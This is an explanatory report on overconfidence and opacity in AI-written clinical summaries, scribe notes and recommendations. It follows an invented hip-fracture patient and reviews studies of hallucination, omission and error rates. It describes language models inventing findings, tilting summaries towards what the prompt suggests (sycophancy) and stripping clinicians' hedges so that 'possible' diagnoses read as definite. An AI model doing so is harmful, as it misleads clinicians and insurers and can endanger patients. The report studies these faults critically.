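# Overconfidence and opacity in AI-generated summaries and recommendations in healthcare

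## Where is AI output used in healthcare work, and what do overconfidence and opacity mean?

Hospitals, clinics and health insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to condense patient records, draft notes and letters, suggest diagnoses and judge whether an insurer should pay for care. Two kinds of software do this work. Generative AI, which includes the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes new text. Predictive AI forecasts outcomes, such as whether a patient will return to hospital or how many days she will need in rehabilitation. An AI summary is a language model's condensed account of a patient's record, hospital stay or visit. An AI recommendation is a diagnosis, action, urgency level, predicted length of stay or coverage finding that software proposes to a person.

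An AI-generated summary or recommendation is overconfident when it conveys more certainty than the evidence or the system's accuracy supports. It is opaque when the user cannot see what it is based on, how the software produced it or how often such outputs are wrong. Opacity makes overconfidence harder to catch, but they are separate problems. For example, a summary can link every sentence to its source and still make stronger claims than its sources support.

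### One patient, from admission to rehabilitation

Ruth Doyle, an invented patient, is 79 and lives in the United States. She falls at home, breaks her hip and goes to the emergency department, where she also complains of chills and a dry cough. A chest X-ray shows a hazy patch at the base of one lung. The emergency doctor suspects pneumonia but cannot rule out fluid from a failing heart.

An AI scribe (software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note) runs on a doctor's phone while she talks with a patient. She then reads the draft and signs it. Because she was in the room, she can check the note against her own memory, but that check may weaken as she gets used to relying on the scribe. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves, so clinicians who rely on scribes may recall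 less about their patients.

A hospital doctor who has never met Mrs Doyle opens her chart summary, which condenses years of records into a few paragraphs. He can check any line against the full record if he has time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read one simulated general-practice record. A standard appointment in British general practice lasts 10 minutes.

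Decision-support software then suggests a diagnosis of pneumonia and an antibiotic. The doctor has his own evidence from the X-ray, blood tests and stethoscope exam, but he cannot inspect how the software got from the patient's data to the diagnosis. At the change of shift, a nurse reads another AI summary, written for the handoff, and can compare it with the patient's condition.

Surgeons repair Mrs Doyle's hip, and after six days she is ready to move to a rehabilitation facility. A language model drafts the discharge summary, and the hospital doctor, who by now knows the case, corrects and signs it. The facility's staff will depend on the summary most, because they did not see her in hospital and may have little other information. They can examine her and phone the ward, but they cannot easily tell that a sentence about her lungs is more certain than anything the emergency doctor said.

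Before the move, her insurer has to grant prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a service. The hospital may use AI to draft the request, and the insurer may use AI to check whether the request meets its criteria. Claims staff read the AI's finding, and if it points towards refusal, the case may go to a medical director, a physician employed by the insurer or its contractor to decide cases that may end in denial. The claims staff and medical director can compare the finding with the documents the hospital sent, but they cannot examine Mrs Doyle.

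Once Mrs Doyle has moved, a care coordinator sees a predicted length of stay of 16 days. Care coordinators are nurses, therapists or similar professionals who arrange a patient's next stage of care, sometimes on an insurer's behalf. The coordinator can compare the prediction with the therapists' notes on how far Mrs Doyle walks, but may be unable to see which past patients it was based on or how widely their stays varied.

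Mrs Doyle's daughter writes through the patient portal to ask whether her mother should still be taking the antibiotic. WashU IT, the technology department of Washington University in St. Louis, describes a tool that processes this kind of message, draws on relevant parts of the medical record and drafts a reply. A nurse or doctor can check the draft against the chart before sending it, but the daughter can check almost none of it and may not know that software wrote the first version.

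AHRQ describes the clinician's new role as reviewer and "final filter", often with limited insight into how the AI reached its conclusion. Hospitals and insurers rely on this human review, in which a person checks an AI output before it takes effect. In Mrs Doyle's case, the emergency doctor is best placed to catch an error about her lungs but sees only the first document. The people who act on the later documents know less about her lungs and have fewer ways to check.

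### How many hospitals and doctors use these tools

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers collected from 2,203 US hospitals between April and October 2025. After weighting the answers to represent the country, they estimated that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI. Some of the uses relevant to Mrs Doyle's case were much more common than others.

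| Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Drafting visit notes from a recorded consultation | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' course or risks | 70% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Writing patient-portal messages | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Writing discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Summarising the chart for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Generating prior authorizations | 30% |
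| Summarising the chart when a patient arrives from another care setting | 26% |

Growth has been fast, though a little slower than the headline 77% suggests, because that figure also includes tools that run outside the hospital's electronic record system. The share of hospitals with generative AI built into the record system nearly doubled in a year, to 61% in 2025. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that it was 31.5% in the previous year's survey and expected it to reach about half by the end of 2025.

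A hospital counts as a user if it applies the tool at all, so the share of hospitals using it is a poor measure of how many doctors use it. The American Medical Association reported in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026) that 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, 28% to generate chart summaries and 17% for help with diagnosis. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so the gap between 73% of hospitals and 28% of doctors is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many doctors in hospitals with an AI scribe were not using one.

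The hospital survey has no item on the summaries that doctors read before outpatient visits. The figure in circulation for these is 16 million uses a month of the chart summariser from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic records. It appears, for instance, in *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a white paper from Idem Labs, a consultancy that sells audits of clinical AI. The figure comes from Epic's announcement of its AI scribe, which Southwick (2026), in *Epic says AI charting for clinicians gets strong feedback*, dates to February 2026. Epic stated that clinicians used the summariser, called Insights, "over 16 million times each month", nearly three times the level of November 2025. Epic did not define a use. The figure does not count patients or clinicians, and it cannot show how often anyone read the summary closely or relied on it. No independent count seems to exist.

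Later company figures also suggest wide use. *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (Fierce Healthcare, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count in August, more than 300 health systems were using its summaries for clinicians and nurses. Abridge (2026), which sells a rival AI scribe, claimed that its decision support, launched in April, had reached more than 300 health systems.

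Thirty percent of hospitals use AI to generate prior authorization requests, but the survey of hospitals doesn't measure how many insurers use software to answer them. A small part of this exchange already runs inside the record system. Fierce Healthcare reported that four health systems were using real-time prior authorization checks that Epic had set up with UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health.

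### How a language model writes a summary

Before a language model writes about Mrs Doyle, other software gathers some of her notes and sends them to the model with written instructions. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text it has received to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer text. After "admitted with chills, cough and", the word "fever" might get a high probability and "headache" a low one. Because the program often picks partly at random, the same notes and instructions can produce two different summaries.

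The model learned to write fluently through training. Its developers adjusted billions of internal numbers until its predictions fitted an enormous body of human writing, then trained it further on examples and ratings of good answers. In the process it picked up how doctors write, including the brisk, declarative tone of a clinical note. The same calculation produces true and false sentences, and both are equally well written. Human writers often give readers some warning of a mistake, such as a hesitant phrase, a muddled paragraph or a question mark in the margin, but a language model can write "fever" into a record that contains none without any change of tone.

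Token probabilities measure how likely words are, so they are not a direct measure of reliability. If the model splits its weight between "pneumonia" and "lung infection", each looks doubtful although they mean nearly the same thing. A high probability for "fever" may reflect only how often fever follows chills and cough in medical writing. Clinicians do not normally see these numbers. A chatbot will give a percentage if someone asks for one, so Sam Ashoo, a physician at Florida State University quoted in epocrates' *Survey* (2026), goes too far when he says of AI, "You are never going to get out of it a measure of uncertainty." Whether that percentage is reliable has to be tested.

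### Emphasis in an accurate summary

A summary has to leave things out, and what it omits can sway the reader even if every sentence in it is true. Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made this argument early, in a January 2024 viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, Goodman had ChatGPT-4 summarise a small sample of hospital documents with patients' identities removed. Given the same prompt and document, the model produced summaries that listed different conditions and stressed different parts of the patient's history.

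The summary of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned a concern about a heart attack or pneumonia. The viewpoint calls this sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. If Mrs Doyle's doctor asked for "history relevant to pneumonia", the summary would make pneumonia look more likely, and the doctor might then treat the summary as a second opinion.

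In another of Goodman's examples, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added "fever". This is a hallucination, a statement that the source does not support, and a reader could catch it by checking the report. A line-by-line comparison will not expose misleading emphasis in the same way, because the source supports each statement.

The viewpoint demonstrated its argument on a handful of documents, using a model that is now several generations old. It did not test whether the summaries changed clinicians' decisions. For that step it relied on older research showing that the framing of information changes medical decisions, and it called for clinical studies of summaries. Later evidence supports the first part of the argument, about how summaries frame information. In a pilot described by TechTarget, physicians reviewing AI-drafted discharge summaries complained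 that the drafts mentioned some details without stressing them enough, although they judged that these lapses had not altered immediate management. Measuring rates of error and omission would require larger samples than the viewpoint or the pilot used.

### Three forms of overconfidence

An AI output can be overconfident by stating a probability that is too high. For example, the decision-support software might give Mrs Doyle a 90% chance of pneumonia when only 70 of every 100 patients given that figure turn out to have it. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of outputs that prove correct, and anyone with enough recorded outcomes can measure it.

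A summary can also sound more certain than its source. The emergency doctor wrote "possible pneumonia, cannot exclude heart failure", but the discharge summary reads "admitted with pneumonia". A reader can find this fault without outcome data by comparing the two texts in the record. It is a fault even if Mrs Doyle did have pneumonia, because the summary misreports what the doctor knew.

The last form of overconfidence arises in the reader. The software shows "16 days" without indicating how certain that is, and the care coordinator takes it as the date when Mrs Doyle will be fit to go home. Or the summary correctly says "possible pneumonia", and a hurried nurse remembers "pneumonia". A developer could perfect the numbers and wording without fixing this problem, because it depends on layout, habit, workload and the reader's beliefs about computers.

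A closely related problem is automation bias, which AHRQ defines as the tendency to rely too much on automation, particularly under time pressure or a high workload. It can lead a clinician to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. One cause is a mistaken belief about how certain the output is. Another is lack of time, as when a doctor knows a draft could be wrong but signs it because more are waiting. AHRQ also warns of automation complacency, the poor monitoring of systems that seldom fail. A better tool may therefore get less scrutiny, and its remaining errors may be more likely to go unnoticed.

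### Three forms of opacity

A reader who finds "fever" in Mrs Doyle's summary will want to know which note it came from. If the summary does not show this, the source is opaque and the reader has to search the chart. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart-failure patients that link key details to their source documents. But links cannot show what the software never passed to the model. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, summaries received higher ratings when the selected notes included relevant material, such as imaging reports, than when such notes existed but were left out. A doctor who sees only the finished text may not know that the model received only a selection of the notes.

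The model's inner workings are also opaque. Even its developers cannot tell from its billions of internal numbers why it wrote "pneumonia" and not "heart failure". A user can ask the model for its reasons, but it generates that answer word by word, just as it generated the summary, so a plausible explanation does not prove how the output came about. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because trials have shown how often they help and harm. People could defend using an AI tool on similar grounds, provided that someone has measured its errors and published the results.

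That proviso is not met when an organisation does not disclose its criteria and error rates. An insurer knows, or could find out, which rule its software applied to Mrs Doyle's rehabilitation, what score sends a case to a medical director and how many of the software's findings people later overturn. A hospital could sample its AI summaries and count the mistakes. The mathematics does not prevent disclosure in either case. Idem Labs asserts that Epic has neither conducted nor disclosed an independent evaluation of error rates in its generative summaries. Idem Labs sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in reporting that they are missing, but Epic could settle the point by publishing one.

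## How often are AI-written summaries wrong or incomplete?

In most published tests, AI summaries leave out relevant information more often than they invent information. Evaluators have reported hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, in 2% of summaries and in the test notes of 9 out of 20 products. These figures are not comparable because they measure different things. Most of the tests took place at a single hospital or used simulated patients, and several used models that developers have since replaced.

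### Errors per sentence and per summary

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed count of errors and omissions. The researchers had GPT-4 write a clinical note from each of 25 transcripts of mock general-practice consultations. They did this in 18 experiments, most of which changed the instructions or the software's working steps, producing 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, then searched the transcript for relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

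The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47%. They rated 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Omissions affected 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%, and the doctors rated 286 of them as major. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major (44% against 16.7%). However, major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

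A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a summary has many sentences. Suppose that the summary of Mrs Doyle's hospital stay has 40 sentences, that each has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and that an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each sentence then has a 0.9853 chance of being free of hallucinations. The chance that all 40 are free of them is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.55, so the chance of at least one hallucination is:

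1 − 0.9853⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

The summary therefore has about a 45% chance of containing at least one hallucination. The same calculation for major hallucinations gives about 23%.

However, errors in the same summary are probably not independent. Because the model builds on its own text, a false "fever" in the opening line makes it more likely to write later that the fever settled. Long or contradictory records probably also cause more errors than simple ones. In the experiments, the number of errors depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing, the 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, compared with three in one of the best set-ups. Those 54 were more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments.

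The same number of errors affects fewer summaries if the errors cluster. At a rate of 1.47%, a hundred 40-sentence summaries would contain about 59 hallucinated sentences. If the errors were independent, about 45 of the summaries would contain at least one. If hallucinations always occurred three to a summary, only about 20 summaries would contain any, but those 20 would be much less reliable.

The rate may not apply to Mrs Doyle's summary, because it comes from one model and short mock consultations, whereas her summary condenses six days of notes. The researchers also had a commercial interest in the result, since an earlier version of the paper by Asgari and colleagues lists every author under Tortus AI, a London company that develops an AI scribe. They concluded that their best set-ups made fewer errors than human doctors, who averaged one error and four omissions per note in another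 team's study. The comparison is loose because different people did the counting in the two studies.

### Discharge summaries

Stanford Health Care tried out an AI tool for discharge summaries, MedAgentBrief, on real patients. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts a summary from the admission note and the last progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adding the important information from each and tagging every new statement with its source note. Finally, the model checks the draft for claims that the notes do not support, and the software turns the tags into citations.

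Before the live pilot, the researchers tested this process on 30 past hospital stays. For each stay, senior doctors picked three facts that a good summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. Summaries that GPT-4o wrote in a single step contained 48% of these facts. With the MedAgentBrief steps, the figure rose to 65%, so about a third were still missing. Some newer models did better.

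The researchers also had a panel of ten language models look for statements that contradicted the chosen facts. Contradiction rates ranged from 10% to 25%, depending on the model and method. In one case, a patient had switched from one blood thinner to another, but the summary presented the second drug as a new treatment. A doctor reading the summary later would not have known that the patient had already been taking a blood thinner, or that there was a reason for the change.

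The live pilot ran on one ward from August to October 2025 and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eleven hospital doctors received new drafts by email every night and could use or ignore them. They used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the doctors gave feedback on 100 summaries and noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. The omissions included plans for stable long-term conditions and doctors' doubts about the diagnosis. The doctors judged that 88 summaries had no potential for harm even without editing. One seemed likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that the instruction behind that concern posed no risk.

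The pilot's findings, published in JAMA Network Open in May, are encouraging but cannot establish that the summaries are safe, contrary to Stanford University's (2026) announcement. Nobody rated human-written summaries for comparison. The doctors also chose which drafts to comment on, and they commented on 88 of the 219 they had used but only 12 of the 165 they had not used. If they ignored some drafts because of poor quality, the ratings make the tool look better than it was. The doctors reported no severe harm, but even if the 100 drafts they commented on had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

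Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, compared AI drafts with human ones, though not in live use. They selected 100 stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in New York, all from December 2023. Each stay had two summaries, one written by a clinician at the time and one generated by a tool in Epic's record system that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten doctors in training spent ten minutes with each patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each summary without knowing whether a clinician or the AI had written it.

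The trainees changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the human text, measured as changed characters relative to the length of the text. The AI drafts were longer but still had fewer changed characters in total, although this difference could have been due to chance.

Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found the AI-based ones more complete but more prone to confabulations, the researchers' term for hallucinations and other wrong entries. They judged the human-based version freer of these errors in 26% of 200 comparisons and the AI-based version freer in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight. Lighter editing can mean that a draft was better or that its editor trusted it too readily, and both may have been true here.

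Some of the errors occurred because older models could not process the records of a whole hospital stay at once, a limit newer models do not have. The tool therefore worked from summaries of summaries and often got the order of events wrong. According to Becker's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, the hospital has since linked each fact in the drafts to its source note and plans a randomised trial in which only some clinicians will have the tool.

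Stony Brook University reported a much more favourable result. *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*, a UA.News article based on News-Medical's account, describes a comparison of AI and human summaries for 60 hospital stays of 7 to 21 days. Hospital doctors and primary care physicians reviewed the summaries and preferred the AI version for 95% of the stays. They also rated it more accurate and found fewer omissions in it. Both versions contained errors, and the researchers found no significant difference in how harmful these were likely to be. However, with only 60 stays, they could easily have missed a difference in rare, serious errors.

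AI did less well in a larger comparison at a Dutch academic hospital. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-written. They scored the AI versions lower for completeness, about the same for correctness and higher for conciseness. The total scores did not differ, but both reviewers of a pair trusted the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%, and they rejected nine AI summaries outright.

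### Chart summaries

Chart summaries cover years of notes, so they can easily omit information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) had ten doctors try Epic's chart summariser on recent patient records at UC San Diego Health before the hospital put it into use. The doctors commented on 147 summaries, and the researchers counted 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints about missing information, 20 about confusing content and 5 about hallucinations or other errors. One summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, even though it was in one of the notes the tool had summarised.

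Another 27 comments concerned technical limits. The tool used the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle only 8,192 tokens, including the notes and the summary. One doctor complained that this restricted the summary to two notes. Newer models accept far more text, so the problem should have shrunk. A larger limit would not have helped with the transplant assessment, because the model already had the note.

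One of the five errors concerned a patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The paper contains two incompatible accounts of this error. In the discussion, the researchers write that the tool put "severe" in place of "moderate". But the doctor, in a comment quoted elsewhere in the paper, said that the stenosis was severe in the cardiology note and moderate in the summary. The comment is more direct evidence. If the comment is right, the summary made a serious condition look milder, which could lead a doctor to delay treatment.

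The 46 complaints are probably an undercount, because doctors could report only what they noticed, and missing information is harder to notice than a false statement. The doctors also used the tool to rate summaries as positive or negative, and some gave positive ratings to summaries whose faults they described in their comments. A supplier that collects only these ratings will miss some problems.

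Earlier tests in emergency departments also found many omissions. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 visits to a San Francisco hospital. According to Kahl and colleagues, 47% of the summaries in that study left out clinically relevant information. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), AI notes scored lower than doctors' notes for correctness, completeness and safety, though their average scores were still at least 4 out of 5.

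By contrast, raters in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* judged GPT-4 less likely than clinicians to omit important information. The raters could read in full the 70 simulated general-practice records being summarized, and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. However, the AI summaries contained more padding. In 91.9% of ratings of the clinicians' summaries, the rater agreed that there was nothing superfluous, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4's. Overall, the raters slightly preferred the clinicians' summaries, scoring them 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's.

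### AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports how 20 AI scribes performed on the same task. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran the test while choosing products for a list of approved suppliers. It sent every bidder two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General's office later reviewed the evaluators' comments.

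All 20 products that won approval had made mistakes:

- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented information. For example, some notes included blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or stated that there were "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six had gaps of this kind in both.

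These figures are shares of products, so the share of notes that named the wrong drug may be lower than 60%. If each supplier submitted one note per recording, between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes contained a wrong drug. That is still a high rate for an error that could harm a patient. However, the two recordings may have been unusually difficult, and a single unclear drug name could have caused errors in many products.

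The products won approval anyway because accuracy counted for very little. Bidders first declared that their products met the basic requirements. Supply Ontario then scored the products out of 530 points, with up to 159 for a presence in Ontario and only 20 for the accuracy of the notes. The pass mark was 371, with no minimum for accuracy, so a product could score zero on accuracy and still pass. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

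The suppliers also produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. But nothing prevented them from running a recording several times and submitting the best result, so the error counts may make the products look better than they are. The list took effect in April 2025, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*.

Canadian commentators have drawn different lessons from the audit. Doctors who use AI scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the agency's reliance on suppliers' own claims mattered more than the hallucinations. A working group of the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers choose carefully and people review the notes. But the Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked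 a note, so the province could not assume that doctors were checking them.

HealthDay (2026) reports on a comparison of AI scribes with human note takers at the US Veterans Health Administration. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and his colleagues recorded five standardised primary care cases, and 11 AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were AI-generated, scored the notes out of 50 on ten aspects of quality. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a case of acute low back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes scored 20.3. The AI scribes did worst on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

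*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in the outpatient clinics of an Australian hospital service. The study compared 18 AI notes with doctors' notes for the same visits. The AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and the doctors' notes 34.6. The AI notes' lead was largest on thoroughness and organisation, two of the qualities on which scribes had done worst in the American test.

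The Australian scores need some caution because a single member of the project team assigned them. The scribe's notes also scored slightly lower than the doctors' for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5), and the totals did not include a separate score for hallucinations. Of the 43 clinicians who had tried the scribe and replied to a survey, 47% reported hallucinations, including invented drug allergies and blood pressure readings.

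### Time saved

Doctors may overestimate how much time these tools save. TechTarget reports that in the Stanford pilot, more than 65% of the doctors believed the drafts saved time, and nearly a third thought they saved more than 15 minutes per summary. According to the record system's logs, the time spent on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Fifteen minutes is longer than the whole task usually took, though the doctors may also have been counting work that the logs did not capture.

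The researchers suggested that the main benefit was less mental effort. Average exhaustion scores fell during the pilot, though two of the ten doctors who answered the survey had higher burnout scores than before.

There is less evidence on the other tools. In an Australian survey by Memon and colleagues, 84% of responding clinicians felt that the scribe had made them more efficient, but one doctor remarked that double-checking a note could take as long as writing it. GPT-4 took a median of 16 seconds to summarise a simulated general-practice record that clinicians took about 7 minutes to read. A doctor would save nearly all of that time only if she relied on the summary without checking it against the record. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot with heart-failure records in which physicians given source-linked summaries often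 finished chart-review tasks faster and were no less accurate.

### Why the results conflict

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for researchers who test medical summaries, cites reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. A systematic review from September 2026, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, concludes that the evidence is too mixed to say in general whether AI-written reports are safe or save work. One reason is that researchers use different denominators when they calculate error rates.

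| Source | What the figures count | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in the note (hallucinations) or in the transcript (omissions) | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| TechTarget, on the Stanford pilot | Summaries that doctors chose to rate | 2% | 25% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Mentions in doctors' comments on 147 summaries | 5 | 46 |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Products with at least one such error in two tests | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

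The first two hallucination rates differ greatly despite their similar figures, because one is per sentence and the other is per summary. If 1.47% of sentences contained hallucinations, and these occurred independently, about 45% of 40-sentence summaries would have at least one, compared with 2% of summaries at Stanford. Stanford's tool used a newer model and checked its own drafts, which may explain part of the gap. Stanford's doctors may also have missed more hallucinations, because they gave feedback during a working day, whereas the doctors who worked with Asgari and colleagues had to compare every sentence with its source.

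Different definitions of hallucination widen the gap further. Asgari and colleagues counted any sentence that the transcript did not support as a hallucination, including sentences that contradicted it. The Stanford researchers recorded inaccuracies separately from hallucinations and found inaccuracies in 20% of the rated summaries. Many of those would probably have counted as hallucinations under the broader definition.

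How AI notes compare with human ones depends on which humans the researchers choose. In the American scribe test, people wrote notes from recordings for a study. The Australian researchers used notes doctors had written in ordinary clinics, where time is short. One of these doctors admitted that they used to write "very minimalist letters" because full ones took so long. An AI scribe can easily be more thorough than those letters and still fall short of a careful note taker.

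How often summaries are wrong or incomplete also depends on the task. The simulated general-practice records covered only ten appointments each, so GPT-4 could read each record in full, while the tool in San Diego sometimes had room for only two notes. This may be why GPT-4 omitted so little in one study and the San Diego doctors complained so often about omissions. AI may compare better with doctors on long hospital stays, because a busy doctor condensing three weeks of notes is likely to leave a good deal out.

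Raters need the full record to find omissions. Without it, they can judge only how clear and thorough a summary seems. The raters of the general-practice summaries had the full record, and the senior doctors at NYU Langone had ten minutes with each patient's chart. UA.News does not report whether the Stony Brook reviewers checked the summaries against the record. Raters may also be biased even when they are not told who wrote a summary. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the raters correctly guessed whether a clinician or GPT-4 had written the summary 89.8% of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced their scores.

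## Do AI summaries preserve a doctor's doubts?

Language models often remove a doctor's doubts when they condense or reword a clinical note. Du, Lu and Qu tested three models in *Possible or Definite?* (2026). Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time, and they turned about two in five of the statements they retained into definite ones. Telling the models to preserve doubt reduced the problem but did not solve it. The study did not test human summarisers, so it cannot show whether doctors would do better.

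### What each degree of doubt tells the next clinician

Doctors write "possible" or "probable" because an examination or a scan often leaves a diagnosis open, and the next clinician uses that wording to judge what remains to be done. Du and colleagues sort this wording into five levels. For each level, the table gives examples from their word lists, the kind of response called for, and the number of statements in their benchmark (a standard set of test material).

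| Level | Typical wording | What the next clinician might do | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no evidence of", "denies" | Look for another explanation | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | Treat it as the working diagnosis and seek confirmation | 2,147 |
| Possible | "possible", "cannot exclude" | Test further and keep other diagnoses in mind | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | Repeat the test or choose a better one | 467 |
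| Under evaluation only | "rule out", "workup for", "?" | Find out whether the test took place and what it found | 706 |

Doctors can express doubt without using an obviously cautious word such as "possible". Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, studied 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which about one finding in seven was tentative. The most common expression of doubt was "or", as in "pneumonia or fluid". A summary that keeps only one of the alternatives makes the diagnosis look settled, even if it drops no obviously cautious words.

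The wording of a radiology report affects what doctors do. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites research by Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% when a report described a finding as most likely a cyst but did not exclude a tumour, and 2% when it described a benign cyst.

How certain a doctor sounds also carries information about the patient. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, the more certain a scan report sounded, the more likely the patient was to have appendicitis. In *Diagnostic accuracy of clinical examination to identify life- and limb-threatening injuries*, doctors' diagnoses of serious injury were wrong more often when they were unsure than when they were confident.

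Some hedges are more worth keeping than others. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes a proper statement of uncertainty from an evasive phrase that protects the writer. When reviewers in the appendicitis study reassessed only the wording of the reports, without looking at the scans again, the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024), Wang, Lam and colleagues compared 2,662 chest X-ray reports with the same patients' more detailed CT scans. Radiologists tended to be underconfident when they wrote "possibly" and overconfident when they wrote "likely". But a language model that has only the note can't check the scan, so it has no good basis for deciding which doubts to drop.

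### How a possible clot becomes a diagnosis

Suppose Mrs Doyle becomes short of breath two days before she leaves hospital. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and writes, "Possible pulmonary embolism, scan pending." He raises her dose of anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. The scan shows no clot, so he returns her to the low dose that patients take to prevent clots after hip surgery.

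The software does not include the scan report in the notes it passes to the language model. The draft discharge summary reads: "Recovery complicated by pulmonary embolism. Discharged on anticoagulant." The doctor signs it without noticing the mistake.

The receiving doctor at the rehabilitation facility reads in the summary that the patient has a clot and is on a dose too low to treat it. She may raise the dose, which would expose a 79-year-old with a fresh surgical wound to a risk of serious bleeding for no benefit. If the summary had kept the words "possible" and "scan pending", she would probably have looked for the scan result or phoned the ward.

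The care coordinator bases her plans on diagnoses, even though she does not prescribe drugs. She might delay the move while she finds a facility that can monitor a patient with a clot, or arrange a longer stay because she expects a slow recovery.

The claims reviewer finds a diagnosis with no scan to support it. He might ask the hospital for the missing report, which delays the approval, or accept the clot as a reason for more intensive care. If a colleague later finds the negative scan, the insurer may suspect the hospital of exaggerating, although the doctor never claimed that Mrs Doyle had a clot. All three may also have copied "pulmonary embolism" into their own notes, so the next AI summary will draw on several records that state it as fact.

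### How often the models removed doubt

Du and colleagues took 1,200 documents from two research collections, with 200 of each of six types, including discharge diagnoses, accounts of hospital stays, and radiology and pathology reports. A rule-based program then picked out 9,184 statements in which a word such as "possible" applied to a medical condition. The researchers avoided using a language model for this step because they would then have been testing the same kind of system that had helped create the test.

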